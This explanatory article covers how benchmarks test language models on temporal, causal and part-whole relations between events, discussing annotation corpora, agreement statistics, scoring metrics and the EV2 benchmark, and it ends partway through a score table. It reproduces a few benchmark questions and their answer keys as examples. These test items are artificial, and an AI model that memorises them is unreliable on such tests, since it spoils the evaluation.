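# How well language models understand temporal, causal and part-whole relations between events

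## Event relations and the questions that test them

An event relation is a link between two events. One event can come before another, cause it, or be part of it. Readers work out many of these links while following a story, mostly without noticing. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues, which also lets it answer questions about a text. To test how well these models understand event relations, researchers write benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, usually multiple-choice.

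A benchmark score is easy to compute. Its meaning is harder to settle, because a question about two events often has several routes to the right answer. A model may work out the relation from the passage. It may also pick the option whose words go best with the words of the question, or fall back on the order in which such things usually happen, or on the order in which the passage mentions them. A short invented story shows both the relations and the shortcuts:

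> The harbour festival opened on Saturday morning with a song from the school choir. The mayor then gave a speech. Halfway through, the loudspeakers went dead because a storm two days earlier had flooded a cable box. The mayor fetched a megaphone and finished the speech. Across town, while the festival was on, a baker burned a tray of bread. After the festival, an electrician replaced the box.

### Events and three relations between them

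In these tests, an event is something that happens or holds and is named by a word or phrase in the text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) notes that the dictionary definition, "things that happen", leaves "happen" unexplained. The entry also describes a classic division into four kinds. A choir's singing is an activity, which has no built-in end point. Giving a speech is an accomplishment, which takes time and has an end point. Loudspeakers going dead is an achievement, which happens in an instant, and their silence afterwards is a state. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation on Event Reasoning of Large Language Models*, count all four as events.

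Each of the three relations has a converse, which is the same relation read from the other event.

| Relation | In the story | Converse |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The storm came before the speech | The speech came after the storm |
| Causal | The flooding caused the loudspeaker failure | The loudspeaker failure was a result of the flooding |
| Subevent (part-whole) | The festival has the speech as a subevent | The speech is a subevent of the festival |

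"Caused" needs more careful definition than "before". *MAVEN-ERE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 4,480 Wikipedia articles with event relations marked by hand, divides causal relations into causes, which make the later event inevitable, and preconditions, without which the later event would not have happened. Of its 57,992 causal pairs, 47,375 are preconditions, so "causal" in this dataset mostly means "necessary for".

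The second label is close to the idea behind counterfactual theories of causation, developed mainly by the philosopher David Lewis. In this case, the loudspeakers would have kept working if the cable box had stayed dry. Lewis added that cause and effect must be distinct events, and neither may be part of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of saying "hello" loudly. Nobody can do this without saying "hello", but saying it does not cause saying it loudly, because the two are not distinct events. Similarly, there would have been no festival speech without the festival, but the festival did not cause the speech, because the speech was part of it.

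The usual test for the subevent relation is whether one event falls within the other in both time and space. In *HiEve*, a 2014 corpus of 100 news stories, Glavaš, Šnajder and colleagues show why both are needed. A 1943 revolution in Argentina happened during the Second World War but was not part of it, because the war was not fought on Argentine soil. A fire that destroyed much of London struck the same city as a plague but was not part of the plague, because the fire came later. In the harbour story, the burned bread fails the test for the same reason as the revolution, since it happened during the festival but across town. The loudspeaker failure is less clear. It happened at the festival and during it, so it passes the containment test, but Wang and colleagues also require a subevent to be a component of the whole, and a breakdown is an odd component of a festival. Human labellers disagree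 over pairs like this one.

### What follows from what

A competent reader's judgements about events are consistent with one another. A reader who accepts that the storm came before the speech must also accept that the speech came after the storm, and reject the claim that the speech came first. "Before" is also transitive, so if the storm came before the song and the song came before the speech, the storm came before the speech.

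Parthood is transitive too. If the mayor's opening sentence is part of the speech, and the speech is part of the festival, then the sentence is part of the festival. Some philosophers have offered exceptions. A handle is part of a door and the door is part of a house, but few people would call the handle part of the house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003) gives the common reply that such cases rely on a narrower sense of "part". The handle is not a *functional* part of the house, but it is still a part. Glavaš and colleagues used transitivity to save labour. Their annotators linked each event only to the smallest event that contains it, and the remaining links were inferred.

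A part must also fall within the time of its whole. If the speech had continued after the festival ended, only some of the speech would have been part of the festival.

A cause normally does not follow its effect. Lewis held that causation runs in the direction of dependence, and that events typically depend on earlier events and not on later ones. He took this to be a fact about the actual world and left open the possibility of backward causation. He explained the asymmetry by the many traces an event leaves. One small departure from the laws of nature just before the flooding would be enough to prevent it, and everything afterwards would then unfold differently. Removing the flooding while keeping the later world exactly as it was would require a separate departure for each trace, such as the dead loudspeakers and the mayor's memory of fetching the megaphone. Adam Elga and others have attacked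 this explanation, but a reader of the story can rely on the asymmetry without knowing what accounts for it.

The rule applies only to when events begin. "The storm caused the flooding" does not entail that the storm had ended before the flooding began, since it may still have been raging while water filled the cable box. Wang and colleagues allow causal labels both when the first event ends before the second begins and when the two overlap.

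Philosophers disagree about whether causation is transitive. If the storm caused the flooding and the flooding caused the failure, few would object to the conclusion that the storm caused the failure. But the failure also caused the mayor to fetch a megaphone, which enabled the mayor to finish the speech, and it is less clear that the storm caused the mayor to finish it. The case resembles a well-known example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a falling boulder causes a hiker to duck and ducking allows the hiker to walk on. It seems wrong to say that the boulder caused the hiker to walk on. Lewis replied that boulders generally prevent walks, and that people who reject the conclusion let this general truth influence their judgment of the particular case, where the boulder did start the chain. He had a reason to defend transitivity, since his theory used chains of dependence to identify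 the real cause when a second potential cause stood ready to act. A theory that handled those cases in another way could reject transitivity.

Dataset builders have to label causal pairs before this question is settled. Wang and colleagues told annotators to skip any causal pair that followed from two others, then filled in the missing pairs automatically. If an annotator marked each link from the storm to the finished speech as a precondition, this procedure would add a causal label between the two. But the storm doesn't meet the definition of a precondition for the finished speech, because without it the mayor would have finished the speech over the loudspeakers. A model that didn't infer the causal link would be marked wrong, even though its answer would be defensible.

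### Thirteen ways to stand in time

"Before" and "after" describe only some of the ways two events can be related in time. Allen (1983), in *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals*, listed all the possible relations between events that last for some time. Allen treated every event as an interval with a start and an end, because even an event that seems instantaneous, such as finding a letter, can be divided into smaller ones.

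| Relation | Condition | In the story |
|---|---|---|
| X before Y | X ends, and Y starts later | The storm and the speech |
| X meets Y | X ends exactly when Y starts | The song and the speech, if the mayor began on the last note |
| X overlaps Y | X starts first, Y starts before X ends, Y ends last | The speech and the loudspeakers' silence |
| X starts Y | Both start together, X ends first | The song and the festival |
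| X during Y | X starts later and ends earlier | The speech and the festival |
| X finishes Y | X starts later, both end together | The use of the megaphone and the speech |
| X equals Y | Both start and end together | The festival and a road closure of exactly the same length |

The first six relations have converses (after, met by, overlapped by, started by, contains, finished by), and "equals" is its own converse, which makes thirteen. No others are possible, because X can start before Y starts, when Y starts, during Y, when Y ends, or after Y ends, and these cases leave five, three, three, one and one possibilities for when X ends.

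Many tests use fewer labels. One way to do this is to keep "before" and "after" in Allen's strict sense and give the other eleven relations a single label. The speech within the festival, the burned bread within the festival and the silence that outlasted the speech then all receive that label. Another way is to compare only starting points, as the builders of the news corpus MATRES did to raise agreement between annotators, according to *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026). Five of the thirteen relations then become "before", five become "after" and three become ties. The festival and the storm therefore both come "before" the speech.

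Recording only starting points loses inferences as well as distinctions. Under Allen's rules, "the speech was during the festival" and "the festival was before the repair" together imply "the speech was before the repair". Starting points alone show only that the festival began before both the speech and the repair, so a reader cannot tell which of those two came first. Nor can a reader tell whether one event contains another, which is needed to check that a supposed part lies within its whole.

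### Two forms of question

Test writers can ask about a relation in two ways. An event-choice question gives an event and a relation and asks which candidate event fits. A relation-choice question gives two events and asks which relation holds between them. A benchmark called EV2, by Tao and colleagues, uses both forms on the same material. Here is an event-choice question on the harbour story:

*Which event was a result of the flooding of the cable box?*

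- A. the storm
- B. the choir's song
- C. the failure of the loudspeakers
- D. the burning of the bread

The answer is C, and A, B and D are distractors, the wrong options that a test writer supplies. A reader who reasons from the story can rule out each one for a different reason. The storm caused the flooding rather than resulting from it. The song went ahead without trouble, and nothing in the story links the kitchen where the bread burned to the cable box.

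A model could choose C without seeing the story, because cables and loudspeakers often appear together in texts about sound equipment. This association is a surface cue, a feature that predicts the right answer without the model having to work out the relation. If the cue is enough to answer the question, the question has low context dependence, which is the degree to which an answer requires the accompanying passage. Option A makes the cue somewhat less useful, because "storm" is associated with "flooding" at least as strongly as "loudspeakers" is with "cable". If the storm were replaced with something unrelated to flooding, a model could very likely answer correctly from word association alone.

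A relation-choice question on the same story could run:

*What is the temporal relation between the festival and the storm?*

- A. The festival came before the storm.
- B. The festival came after the storm.
- C. The story does not settle the order.

The phrase "two days earlier" counts back from the loudspeaker failure, which happened on the festival's opening day, so the answer is B. This time, a model that assumes events happened in the order they are told will wrongly choose A, because the story mentions the festival first. In 360 narratives that Sakhawat and colleagues wrote and annotated, the text reverses the true order in 23.9% of the pairs with a before or after relation, so that assumption is right for about three pairs in four. A model that always answers "before" will also get this question wrong, but only because the question names the festival first. If it named the storm first,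 "before" would be correct.

The border between a cue and a clue is not sharp. The word "because" in the story marks a cause, and using it is a legitimate part of understanding English. But a question that can be answered from a single connective is a weak test of whether a model can work out an unstated causal relation, so Tao and colleagues had annotators rewrite event descriptions that began with phrases such as "After ...". General knowledge raises a similar difficulty. People know that storms cause floods and that speeches belong to ceremonies, and psychologists and computer scientists call such knowledge of how types of event usually go together an event schema. This is real knowledge about events, but it is available without the passage and misleads whenever a particular story departs from the usual course.

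### Scores and what to compare them with

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. It needs a point of comparison, and one of the simplest is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Suppose a test has ten relation-choice questions, and the right answer is "before" for seven, "after" for two and "simultaneous" for one. Answering "before" every time gives an accuracy of 0.70. A model also scores 0.70 if it gets both "after" pairs, the "simultaneous" pair and four of the "before" pairs right, and labels the other three "after".

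Macro-F1 separates the two. For each label it combines precision (of the times the model gave this label, how often it was right) with recall (of the times this label was right, how often the model gave it). Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, writes the combination for one label as

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (times given + times true),

and macro-F1 is the plain average over all labels, so that a rare label weighs as much as a common one.

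| | Accuracy | F1 "before" | F1 "after" | F1 "simultaneous" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "before" | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| The model | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Real datasets can be just as lopsided. "Before" accounts for 86% of the temporal relations that Wang and colleagues recorded. In the narratives of Sakhawat and colleagues, which use all thirteen of Allen's relations, always answering "before" gives an accuracy of 0.607 and a macro-F1 of 0.058. The macro-F1 is low because it averages the scores for all thirteen labels, and twelve of them are zero.

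Macro-F1 also has weaknesses. When a label has few examples, a single answer can change the score a lot. If the model in the table had called the one "simultaneous" pair "before", its macro-F1 would have dropped from 0.77 to 0.41. Opitz adds that macro-F1 still depends on the mix of labels in the data, and that researchers use the name for two different formulas, whose results can differ by as much as 0.5.

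Event-choice questions need another yardstick, since their options change from one question to the next and no single event is the most common answer. The comparison there is chance, which is one in four with four options. The correction for guessing puts tests with different numbers of options on one scale:

corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance).

The formula turns a score of 60% into 47% on a four-option test and 40% on a three-option test. A score at the level of blind guessing becomes zero, and a perfect score stays perfect. *Effect of Chance Success Due To Guessing on Error of Measurement* gives the version school examiners know, in which the examiner divides the number of wrong answers by one less than the number of options and subtracts the result from the number of right answers. Dividing that difference by the number of questions produces the formula above.

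The correction removes only the average gain from blind guessing. Frary explains in the *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* that such scoring does not aim to discourage guessing by someone who can already rule out an option. A model that eliminates two distractors on every four-option question, by whatever means, and guesses between the remaining two options will score 50%, or 33% after correction. A model that knows a third of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest will get the same corrected score.

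### What "understand" can mean in a test

No multiple-choice test can show whether a language model understands anything the way a person does. Researchers can measure four narrower things, and a model can have some without the others.

In the least demanding sense, a model understands event relations if it answers correctly more often than it would by guessing at random or always giving the same answer. A stronger sense also requires its answers to follow the passage. Suppose a new version of the harbour story has a child trip over the loudspeaker plug, while the flooded cable box disrupts the thermostat of the bakery's oven. The result of the flooding is now the burned bread. A model that uses the story will switch its answer from C to D, while one that relies on the usual connection between cables and loudspeakers will still answer C.

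A model's answers may also be consistent with one another. If it places the storm before the festival, it should place the festival after the storm when the question is reversed, and it should accept what follows from a chain of its answers. A model that always answers "before" fails when the question is reversed. Finally, a model may still find the right relation when the test removes cues by dropping the word "because", moving the storm to the start of the story, and making the wrong options as closely connected with the question as the right one.

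Agreement among a model's answers is the easiest of these to mistake for understanding. A model that always assumed events happened in the order in which a text mentions them would pass every consistency check, because order in a text, like order in time, has converses and is transitive. The model would still wrongly place the storm after the festival.

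## How human annotators decide the right answers

A model's answer counts as correct when it matches an answer key written by people called annotators. They read texts in which the events are already highlighted and label the relation between pairs of events, following written guidelines. The labelled texts form a corpus, which benchmark builders may reuse for years. Different guidelines can produce different keys for the same text, and two careful annotators often disagree even when they follow the same guidelines.

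### Ordering events in time

The annotators of TimeBank, a 2003 corpus of news articles, marked only the relations that seemed important to the story and left most pairs of events unlabelled. In *An Annotation Framework for Dense Event Ordering*, Cassidy, McDowell and colleagues (2014) took 36 of those articles and labelled every pair of events in the same sentence or in neighbouring ones. Their corpus, TimeBank-Dense, has six labels: before, after, includes, is included, simultaneous and vague. The four authors labelled the articles themselves, at least two to each article, using software that required a label for every pair.

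The label "vague" was meant for pairs of events whose order the text leaves open. Annotators chose a definite relation only if they were 80% confident that the writer wanted readers to infer it. When two annotators chose different labels, the pair was also labeled "vague". For example, one article reports that firefighters ordered the evacuation of nearby homes and said they would monitor the ground. One annotator thought the monitoring could already have begun and would outlast the evacuation, so they labeled the evacuation as happening during the monitoring. The other chose "vague", which became the answer in the answer key.

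"Vague" accounts for 46% of all labels in the corpus, but both annotators chose it in only 28% of those cases. In another 55%, one annotator chose "vague" and the other a definite relation, and in the remaining 17% they chose definite relations that conflicted. The label covers both pairs whose order the text leaves unclear and pairs that the annotators read differently. A model that gives one annotator's definite answer for a disputed pair is marked wrong.

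The two annotators who shared the most work gave the same label to 65% of 9,282 pairs. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which has the same form as the correction for guessing:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Based on how often each annotator used each label, the two would agree on about 20% of pairs by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa of 0.56. The highest kappa for any two annotators on the project was 0.64.

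Ning, Wu and Roth (2018), in *A Multi-Axis Annotation Scheme for Event Temporal Relations*, attributed low agreement partly to the task itself. Writers rarely say when an event stops. In a trial with paid online workers, 67% of answers about which event started first matched the experts', compared with 37% for which event ended first. Only 11% of workers passed the entrance test on end points. The researchers therefore left end points out of their own corpus, MATRES, which covers the same 36 articles and which they later extended.

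In MATRES, annotators also no longer compare events on different timelines, and intentions, opinions and hypotheses are kept on timelines separate from actual events. Comparisons across timelines can have more than one answer. In one article, Serbian police tried to restore order and 51 people died in clashes. Restoring order came before the deaths if the phrase refers to the attempt, but after them if it refers to the result.

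For each remaining pair, workers answered two questions: could X have started before Y, and could Y have started before X? Two yeses mean "vague", two noes mean "equal", and one yes gives the order. Two experts who tried the scheme on about 400 pairs agreed with a kappa of 0.84. The online workers who then labelled the articles matched the experts on 88% of test questions.

MATRES orders events by when they start, so it labels overlapping events "before" or "after". In one sentence, President Clinton discusses the Iraq crisis with an ally who has backed his threat of force. The backing may well have continued through the discussion, and TimeBank-Dense labels the pair "vague". MATRES places the discussion after the backing because the backing started first. A model that describes the two as overlapping has understood the sentence, but its answer won't match the MATRES label.

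Ning and colleagues converted the TimeBank-Dense labels to starting points and compared them with the MATRES labels on 1,783 shared pairs. By their counts, the two sets agree on 54%. About three quarters of the mismatches are pairs labeled vague in TimeBank-Dense but given a definite label in MATRES. Many of these are probably not errors, since the order of two starts can be clear when the order of the ends is not. The disagreement on "equal" is harder to explain, since only two of the 32 pairs with simultaneous starts in TimeBank-Dense are "equal" in MATRES. Eirew, Bar and Dagan (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, repeated the comparison on 983 pairs and also found strong agreement on "before" and "after" but significant inconsistency in "vague" and "equal".

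For MAVEN-ERE, the Wikipedia corpus, Wang and colleagues had an annotator sort the starts and ends of events along a timeline instead of labelling pairs of events. An expert revised the timeline, and software derived the temporal relations from it. Events that the annotator could not order went on separate timelines and received no temporal relation to each other. When the team repeated the whole procedure on 100 articles, the two versions agreed with a kappa of 0.68.

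### What counts as a cause

Caselli and Vossen (2017), in *The Event StoryLine Corpus*, labelled 258 news articles about events such as earthquakes, shootings and trials. Two experts linked each event to others in the article that helped to explain why it happened. The corpus, EventStoryLine, is a standard test of causal relations, but its links cover much more than causes. An event may explain another by enabling it, being part of its circumstances, or being a subevent. Only 117 of the links are causal relations that the text states explicitly.

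The experts also chose which pairs to link, so they could disagree because one of them overlooked a pair. Caselli and Vossen measured agreement with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of choices two experts share, divided by the total number of choices the two made. Agreement averaged 0.64 over four topics, ranging from 0.48 for a prison escape to 0.72 for a shooting.

Wang and colleagues used the narrower definitions of cause and precondition given earlier. Three annotators labelled each article, and a majority vote decided each label. Their average agreement (kappa) was 0.70.

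In the harbour story, the labels depend on these definitions. The mayor fetched a megaphone because the loudspeakers had failed. Under the MAVEN-ERE definition, the opening of the festival is a precondition of the fetching, because without the festival there would have been no speech and no need for a megaphone. Few people would mention this background condition as a cause. The failure is also labelled a precondition, because it did not make the fetching inevitable. The mayor could have shouted instead. An EventStoryLine annotator might link the opening to the fetching as a circumstance, or leave it out because it explains so little. A model that names only the failure gives the answer most people would give, but misses a relation in at least one dataset's answer key.

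Separate labels for causes and preconditions may not improve agreement. Eirew, Nachshoni and colleagues (2024) note in *EventFull* that even experts agree poorly when they have to tell the two apart. *EventFull* asked annotators only which earlier events caused a given one. In a pilot on six news articles, three non-experts reached a kappa of 0.78, though the pilot covered only the 16 to 18 most prominent events in each article, which probably raised agreement. With a single label, each annotator also has to decide alone which background conditions count as causes.

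The corpora also differ on chains of causes. Wang and colleagues filled in links by transitivity, so if A causes B and B causes C, A is also linked to C. Caselli and Vossen did not infer links this way. Their corpus links an earthquake to people being trapped only because the earthquake is itself an answer to why they were trapped.

### Parts and consequences

Two annotators labelled the same 30 articles of HiEve, a corpus of news stories with subevent relations, and agreed with an F-score of 69%. Glavaš and colleagues calculated this score by treating one annotator's links as correct, scoring the other's against them, and combining precision and recall. The score does not correct for chance agreement, so it is not comparable with a kappa. The annotators then labelled 35 more articles each and settled their disagreements together. A fair share of the disagreements were lapses of concentration.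 Each article took about half an hour to label.

The kappa for subevents in MAVEN-ERE is 0.75, but its annotators had an easier task because they considered only pairs in which the timeline already placed one event inside the other.

That restriction matters when an event both happens within another event and results from it. *EventRelBench* (Gong, Zheng and Hu, 2025), a benchmark that reuses several of these corpora, illustrates the subevent relation with a storm in Japan during which the wind blew over a shed and killed an 81-year-old man. The death falls within the storm in time and place, so it passes the containment test, but most people would call it a consequence of the storm rather than a part of it.

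HiEve has no causal label, so its annotators could record the death only as a subevent of the storm or as unrelated to it. MAVEN-ERE has causal labels, but only for pairs in which one event comes before the other or partly overlaps it. If the timeline places the death inside the storm, annotators cannot mark the storm as its cause. An EventStoryLine link could mean either that the death was part of the storm or that it was a result. A model that answers "result" may therefore be right or wrong depending on which corpus the question comes from.

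| Corpus | Relation | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeBank-Dense | Time | Two or more of the four authors per article | Kappa 0.56 to 0.64 |
| MATRES | Time (starts only) | Online workers | Kappa 0.84 (two experts, about 400 pairs) |
| EventStoryLine | Explanation | Two experts | Dice 0.64 |
| HiEve | Subevent | Two annotators | F-score 69% |
| MAVEN-ERE | Time | One annotator, then an expert | Kappa 0.68 |
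| MAVEN-ERE | Cause | Three per article | Kappa 0.70 |
| MAVEN-ERE | Subevent | Three per article | Kappa 0.75 |

### Answers that rest on plausibility

Some causal tests have no passage. Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)* contains 1,000 questions, each with a short premise and two alternatives. One premise is that a man broke his toe, and the possible causes are a hole in his sock and a hammer he dropped on his foot. Random guessing gets 50% right. The question writers tried to choose wrong alternatives that simple word association could not rule out, but later researchers still found cues in them.

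The hammer is the right answer because people find it more plausible, and the question comes with no story that could make it false. e-CARE, a dataset from 2022, has more than 21,000 questions of the same kind, each with a written explanation of why the cause leads to the effect. ConceptNet, a large network of general statements about words and phrases, includes links for "causes" and "has subevent", which benchmark builders can turn into questions. A "causes" link from "storm" to "flood" means that storms tend to cause floods, not that any particular storm did. Questions built from such links, like those in COPA and e-CARE, therefore test knowledge of event schemas rather than the reading of a passage.

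### Pairs that nobody labelled

Cassidy and colleagues point out that an unlabelled pair of events is ambiguous, because the annotator may have considered it and found no relation, or may never have looked at it. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Eirew and colleagues report that 79% of possible event pairs per article have no label in MATRES and 78% have none in TimeBank-Dense, largely because annotators compared only events in the same or neighbouring sentences.

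In tests of causes and subevents, researchers commonly treat unlabelled pairs as a separate class, "none", which is usually by far the largest. Of the 29,956 event pairs in HiEve, 2,257 have a subevent relation, so a program that always answered "none" would be 92% accurate. Researchers therefore tend to report precision and recall only for the related pairs. Those scores depend on how complete the annotations are, because when a model finds a true relation that the annotators missed, its answer is counted as a false positive.

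*SERE* (2026), a study of causal relations, reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, found 83% of the causal pairs in EventStoryLine, 81% in an older corpus called Causal-TimeBank and 92% in MAVEN-ERE. Its precision was 28%, 5% and 23%, so most of the pairs it labeled causal were not marked as causal in the answer keys. The model may label too many pairs as causal. The answer keys may also omit many real causal pairs, and Causal-TimeBank has only 318 in 183 articles. Someone would have to read the supposed false alarms to find out how much each explanation contributes.

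A benchmark builder can avoid the problem by asking only about labelled pairs, but such a benchmark cannot test whether a model recognises that two events are unrelated.

Researchers must also choose whether to score pairs labelled "vague". *WISTERIA* (2026), a study of temporal relations, leaves them out of its scores on TimeBank-Dense and MATRES and describes this as common practice. This removes many of the pairs on which annotators disagreed, but also every pair that could test whether a model can recognize that a text leaves the order of events open. The effect is larger in TimeBank-Dense, where 45% of event pairs are labelled "vague", than in MATRES, where 11% are.

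"Equal" makes up about 4% of the pairs in both corpora and is among the labels on which the two keys agree least. Macro-F1 gives each of the four MATRES labels the same weight, so "equal" still determines a quarter of the score.

### The score of a perfect reader

TimeBank-Dense labels a pair "vague" when its annotators disagree, so even they would not have scored 100% against the answer key. Under this rule, on the 9,282 pairs that the two main annotators shared, one would score 83% and the other 74%. The annotator who chose "vague" more often (2,847 times against 1,994) would score higher, because a "vague" answer matches the key even when the other annotator chose something else.

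Agreement between two people is not a strict upper limit on a model's score. Suppose three annotators answer questions with two options, and each is independently right 85% of the time. Any two of them will agree on about 75% of the questions, but the majority will be right on 94%, so a perfect reader would score 94% against the majority's answers. Voting works here because the errors are accidental, but it can't produce a correct answer where the text supports two readings.

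It therefore matters how much disagreement is accidental, and the evidence is mixed. The lapses of concentration in HiEve were accidental, but *Dense Temporal Annotation on a Timeline* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2019) argues that many disagreements about time are not. Two of its authors relabelled all 36 TimeBank-Dense articles, this time covering every pair of events, and reached a kappa of 0.68 after many rounds of discussing the guidelines. In one example, a man returns to Boston, buys a cinema ticket, has a coffee and goes to see a film, having already read the book. The text does not say whether he read it before he bought the ticket, but many readers will infer that he did, because reading a book takes longer than getting to a cinema. The authors tried to forbid such inferences but found that annotators could not consistently suppress them.

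*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) reports a similar result for a related task, labelling the unstated connection between two pieces of text, such as cause or contrast. It sorts 300 individual labels by the likely reason for disagreement and attributes only 11% to error. Many of the others were defensible readings.

A few teams have measured label errors. *Identifying while Learning for Document Event Causality Identification* (2024) describes a check of EventStoryLine for contradictions, such as an event that causes itself under another name, or a loop of causes. The check reduced the number of causal links from 5,625 to 5,478, or by 2.6%. It could catch only contradictions, so the true error rate is probably higher. Gong and colleagues checked a sample of their own benchmark's labels and judged 91.7% correct. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Eirew and colleagues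 report a similar check of OmniTemp, a newer corpus that follows the MATRES rules but covers every pair of selected events in an article. One of them relabelled 50 pairs and matched the original labels on 46. With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%.

If 92% of the labels in a test are right, a perfect reader will score about 92%, and a model can score higher only by reproducing the annotators' mistakes or habits. Systems trained on a corpus can learn those habits. In the same 2025 experiments, the best trained system beat GPT-4o, which had received only instructions, by 18 points on MATRES and by 6 on OmniTemp. Eirew and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels in older corpora such as MATRES may partly explain the wider gap. MATRES also has several times as many training examples, so the system trained on it may simply have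 learned more about temporal relations.

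## A benchmark that asks about the same events in two ways

MATRES tests temporal relations and e-CARE tests causal ones, but the two benchmarks also differ in the form of the question, the kind of text and the rules behind the answer key. Comparing scores on them therefore cannot show whether language models are worse at temporal relations than causal ones. Chan and colleagues made this kind of comparison in a 2023 evaluation of ChatGPT, and Tao and colleagues criticise them for attributing the whole gap in scores to the relations.

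EV2 holds most of these things constant. Tao and colleagues published its final form in 2025, with 491 short scenarios. Each scenario has an abstract version that describes event types, such as "study", and a concrete version that describes particular events, such as a student's evenings in the library. The same scenarios are used for event-choice questions with four options and relation-choice questions with three, and both types of question cover all three relations. There are 491 event-choice and 735 relation-choice questions for the concrete versions, and about as many for the abstract versions.

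### Building the scenarios

In a pilot, annotators invented the scenarios, but they worked slowly and wrote only about the most common events. Tao and colleagues therefore used software to draft the material. They started from a commonsense knowledge graph built on ConceptNet, which links verb phrases by the relations "causes", "before" and "has subevent". They kept phrases of at most two words, used GPT-4 to help pick out the abstract ones, and dropped the most frequent as too generic. A program then split the graph into small connected pieces, each meant to cover one scenario.

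The graph had no links for the converse relations, so the team copied each piece of it with every arrow reversed. For example, "a storm causes a flood" became "a flood is a result of a storm". GPT-4 then wrote a concrete event for each event type, so that the events together told a coherent story with characters, a place and a time. The concrete events kept the relations between their event types.

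This produced 1,600 pairs of abstract and concrete graphs. Eight annotators checked 200 pairs each and discarded any that could not be fixed, for example because the relations were wrong or the events did not form a story. This left 491 pairs, or 31%.

Ten other annotators rewrote the remaining pairs. They corrected the relations, chose one event to ask about and another as the answer, and wrote three distractors with the help of 15 suggestions from GPT-4. They also removed openings such as "After ...". *From Single- to Cross-Document* (2026), a newer benchmark, takes a similar precaution by leaving out pairs joined by words like "because".

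Three validators then deleted questions that had faulty logic, had a second correct option, or could be answered without the context. The number they deleted is unknown, because the paper gives 491 graph pairs both before the rewriting and in the finished benchmark. A 2024 version of the paper describes a different check, in which inspectors rated 100 questions and judged 91% correct and 92% dependent on the context. With a sample of 100, the true share of correct questions could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%. The inspectors' ratings also apply to an earlier, larger set, with 558 concrete event-choice questions.

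EV2's instructions also required annotators to make every scenario correct as "high-probability knowledge" and to ignore unlikely situations. The stories therefore follow the usual course of events, so we cannot tell from a right answer whether a model used the story or an event schema.

### What a model sees

In EV2, a question on a concrete scenario begins with a list of numbered event descriptions, out of order and mixed with the distractors, instead of a continuous passage. The context then states some of the relations, for instance that event 9 is a subevent of event 30, and the model has to supply one more. A relation-choice question also names the kind of relation, so the model never has to decide whether a link is causal or merely temporal. For example, the question might ask for the causal relationship between two events and offer "causes", "is result of" and "no obvious causal relationship"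 as answers.

Tao and colleagues print three concrete event-choice questions in their appendix, and all three have problems. One is about Alice, an environmental science student. Event 86 is a weekend she spent alone in a cabin, reflecting on natural systems, and the question asks which event has event 86 as a subevent. The answer key gives her discussions with her mentor, a professor. This is reasonable for the abstract event types, since thinking is part of talking to someone, but it is wrong in the story because a weekend alone cannot be part of those discussions.

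In another question, a burglary victim testifying in court mentions the burglar's tattoo. The question asks what this testimony caused. According to the answer key, it caused someone in the audience to leave and later kill a witness. But two of the distractors also describe results of the testimony. In one, a juror decides to look into the tattoo's design "upon hearing" it, and in the other, a juror has a panic attack "upon hearing" it.

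In the third, a debate between rival groups leads to a fight, and a journalist's arm is broken. The question is what caused the debate. The options are a series of mediation workshops, a session of legislators, a road accident, and a competition that brought activists together to discuss their differences. Most readers would choose the competition without reading the context. Its description also begins by calling it "the root of the evening's events". In a sample answer, GPT-4 sorted the options into types and rejected the workshops because conflict resolution "typically follows" a debate.

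Three examples are too few to estimate an error rate. The courtroom question is a worked example shown to models rather than a scored item, and all three may predate the last round of checks.

### Inferring a relation along a path

When a direct link joins two events in the graph, that link is the answer to a question about them. When other events lie between them, Tao and colleagues inferred the relation with a set of rules. The validity of the rules for time depends on what "before" means, so the table shows whether they hold under Allen's strict meaning and under the MATRES convention, which compares only starting points.

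| Links from A to B and from B to C | Inferred | Valid if A must end first? | Valid if A must start first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| before, before | A before C | Yes | Yes |
| before, causes | A before C | Yes | Yes |
| causes, before | A before C | No, A may still be going on | Yes |
| before, has subevent | A before C | Yes | Yes |
| has subevent, before | A before C | No, C may also lie within A | Yes |

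The harbour story shows why the order of the links matters. The storm came before the festival and the festival had the speech as a subevent, so the storm came before the speech. *Joint Constrained Learning for Event-Event Relation Extraction* (2020) uses this inference to train a system to assign consistent temporal and subevent labels. When the links are in the opposite order, the festival had the song as a subevent and the song came before the speech, so the rule places the festival before the speech. Strictly, this is false, because the festival was still going on during the speech.

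The printed prompts define "before" only as meaning that one event "occurs before" another. A model that interprets the word strictly could answer "vague" for the festival and the speech, which would count as an error under the rule.

The rules for causes also give wrong results in some cases. If a song is a subevent of a festival and the song causes applause, the rules infer that the festival causes the applause. But the applause is also part of the festival, and on Lewis's account a whole does not cause its own parts. When one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the rules infer only that the first happened before the third, which avoids the dispute over whether causation is transitive.

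All these inferences were drafts. The annotators later revised the relations to make them "strictly valid", and the validators checked the logic again. Nobody has reported how many faulty inferences they caught.

### The scores

Tao and colleagues tested 11 models, eight of them small open models. All 11 date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models have since overtaken them. The table gives the tested models' accuracy on the concrete scenarios, with scores corrected for guessing in brackets.

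| Model | Event choice (%) | Relation choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.4 (58) | 63.8 (46) |
| GPT-4o | 66.6 (55) | 62.0 (43) |
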